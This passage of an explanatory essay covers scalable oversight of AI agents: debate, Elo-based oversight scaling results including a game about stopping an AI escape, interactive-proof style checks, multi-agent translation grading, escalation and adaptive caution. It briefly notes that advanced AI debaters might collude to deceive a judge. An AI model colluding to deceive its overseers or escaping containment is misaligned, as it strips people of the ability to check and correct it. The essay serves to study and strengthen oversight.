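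The debaters have identified a doubtful phrase, so the tenant doesn't have to decide who won. The agent can add *tsūjō sonmō wa nozoku*, "excluding ordinary wear", and the tenant can check it. They should use a dictionary they have found themselves, because a debater could invent an entry. If both systems have the same blind spot, both may fail to mention the doubtful phrase.

### When the agent improves and the principal does not

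The tenant's Japanese won't improve each time a company releases a better agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a growing gap in ability affects oversight. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is E_H and the overseer's is E_G, the overseer wins with probability

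1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight when the opponent was 400 points stronger in general ability, which need not mean 400 points stronger at the game. The chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the liar in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting a hidden fault in code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. All four chances fell further as the gap widened.

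Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing. On one set of questions, better models made better judges, but better debaters were no more persuasive. This more useful finding supports upgrading the checker whenever the agent improves. These results come from games between older models, in a language every player could read. The researchers also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

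Researchers have also studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each step. If a hospital lets each AI checker approve its replacement, and each approval is sound 90% of the time, the first three approvals are all sound only 73% of the time. Having a translator test every new checker directly is safer.

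### Checks that add up

A tenant who gets ten sensible answers from the agent may feel that the evidence is growing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when that feeling is justified. It starts from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

A passed check counts as evidence only if the check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover answers. If that chance is q for each of k independent checks, a false claim has at most a (1 − q)ᵏ chance of passing them all. One test of whether large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly has a q of one half, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent runs.

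Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements, checking one randomly chosen requirement against fixed records has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a bad schedule.

The tenant could try this by having a translator explain randomly chosen sentences from a letter. If one sentence in a 20-sentence letter is wrong, 20 random choices, with repeats allowed, still have a 36% chance of missing it, so the translator might as well read the whole letter. Random checks are better suited to auditing many messages than to reviewing one.

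We don't know how likely it is that asking the agent to explain itself will expose a mistake, so even ten good explanations don't prove that its work is correct, though they may suggest what to check next. Extra checks can also lead to correct work being rejected. If the tenant wrongly rejects a correct sentence 2% of the time, a 20-sentence letter with no mistakes has a 33% chance of having at least one sentence rejected.

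The mathematics can account for human mistakes, but someone has to supply the error rates. The researchers' simulations used only AI models, and the answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Debate as a way of grading translations

AI systems can also debate a translation without a human judge. In *M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024), a model checks separately for mistakes in accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. When it flags a mistake, one agent defends the finding and another disputes it. A final agent then combines the results into a grade. The system found 78% of the mistakes that human experts had marked in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, compared with 54% for an earlier method that used a single prompt. Only 41% of the system's flags were correct, so a principal would still get many false alarms.

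Most of the improvement came from dividing the task into four categories. Removing the categories lowered the overall score by 0.041 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while removing the debate lowered it by only 0.006. Existing debate methods, used without the categories, scored lower than the single prompt.

In *DITING*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a better result for debate itself. Two agents scored translations of Chinese web novels and argued over their differences, and a judge decided the final score. These final scores followed expert ratings more closely than the scores from a single agent using the same model. But the 300 translations in the test came from only 12 Chinese sentences.

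More recent work has not settled the question. The 2026 comparison of AI checkers in *Beyond Prompts* divided up the task as *M-MAD* does, but left out the debates because they work differently and need a different amount of computing. For now, the tenant's best option is to ask a checker about changed meanings, missing content, wrong terms and tone in four separate requests. The tenant can leave a debate until the checker raises something specific to argue about.

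### Deciding when to escalate

An organisation with many messages to check can have cheap checkers handle the easy ones and pass the rest to stronger checkers. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system in which an AI judge gives a verdict only if it is confident enough, and otherwise hands the case to a stronger judge. The system sets the required confidence so that its verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. A hospital could add a translator as the last step, to check the messages that no AI judge is confident enough to decide.

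To set the level, the hospital needs translators' verdicts on a sample of messages, which a spot audit can provide. The guarantee holds only for messages like those in the sample. If the hospital calibrates the judge on appointment letters and then uses it on medication instructions, the agreement rate may be much lower.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a system that adjusts its level of caution as results come in. Several overseers score each action the agent proposes, and the system penalizes the action if its scores differ from those of a safe default, with λ setting the size of the penalty. After each action, λ becomes λ + η(ℓ − α), where ℓ measures the harm done from 0 to 1, α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of each adjustment.

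Suppose a hospital's target for serious errors is 2%, and its safe default is to call an interpreter. Each serious error raises λ by 0.98η and each good message lowers it by 0.02η, so it takes 49 good messages to cancel one error. In the long run, the average error rate settles at or below the target, even if the messages become harder. Overman and Bayati confirmed this on programming tasks and text-based games, but not on translation.

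The method depends on learning whether each action did harm. If a hospital audits 3% of its messages and counts the unread ones as correct, its true error rate could be as high as 67% while the recorded rate stays at 2%. The hospital should choose the messages to audit at random and adjust λ only after those messages.

Even a 2% error rate allows 200 mistakes in 10,000 messages, and the guarantee would still hold if all 200 were wrong doses. The hospital therefore needs a separate, lower target for dangerous messages, or a translator to read every one. The tenant giving notice on the flat sends only one such letter, so a system that becomes more cautious after an error would adjust too late to help.
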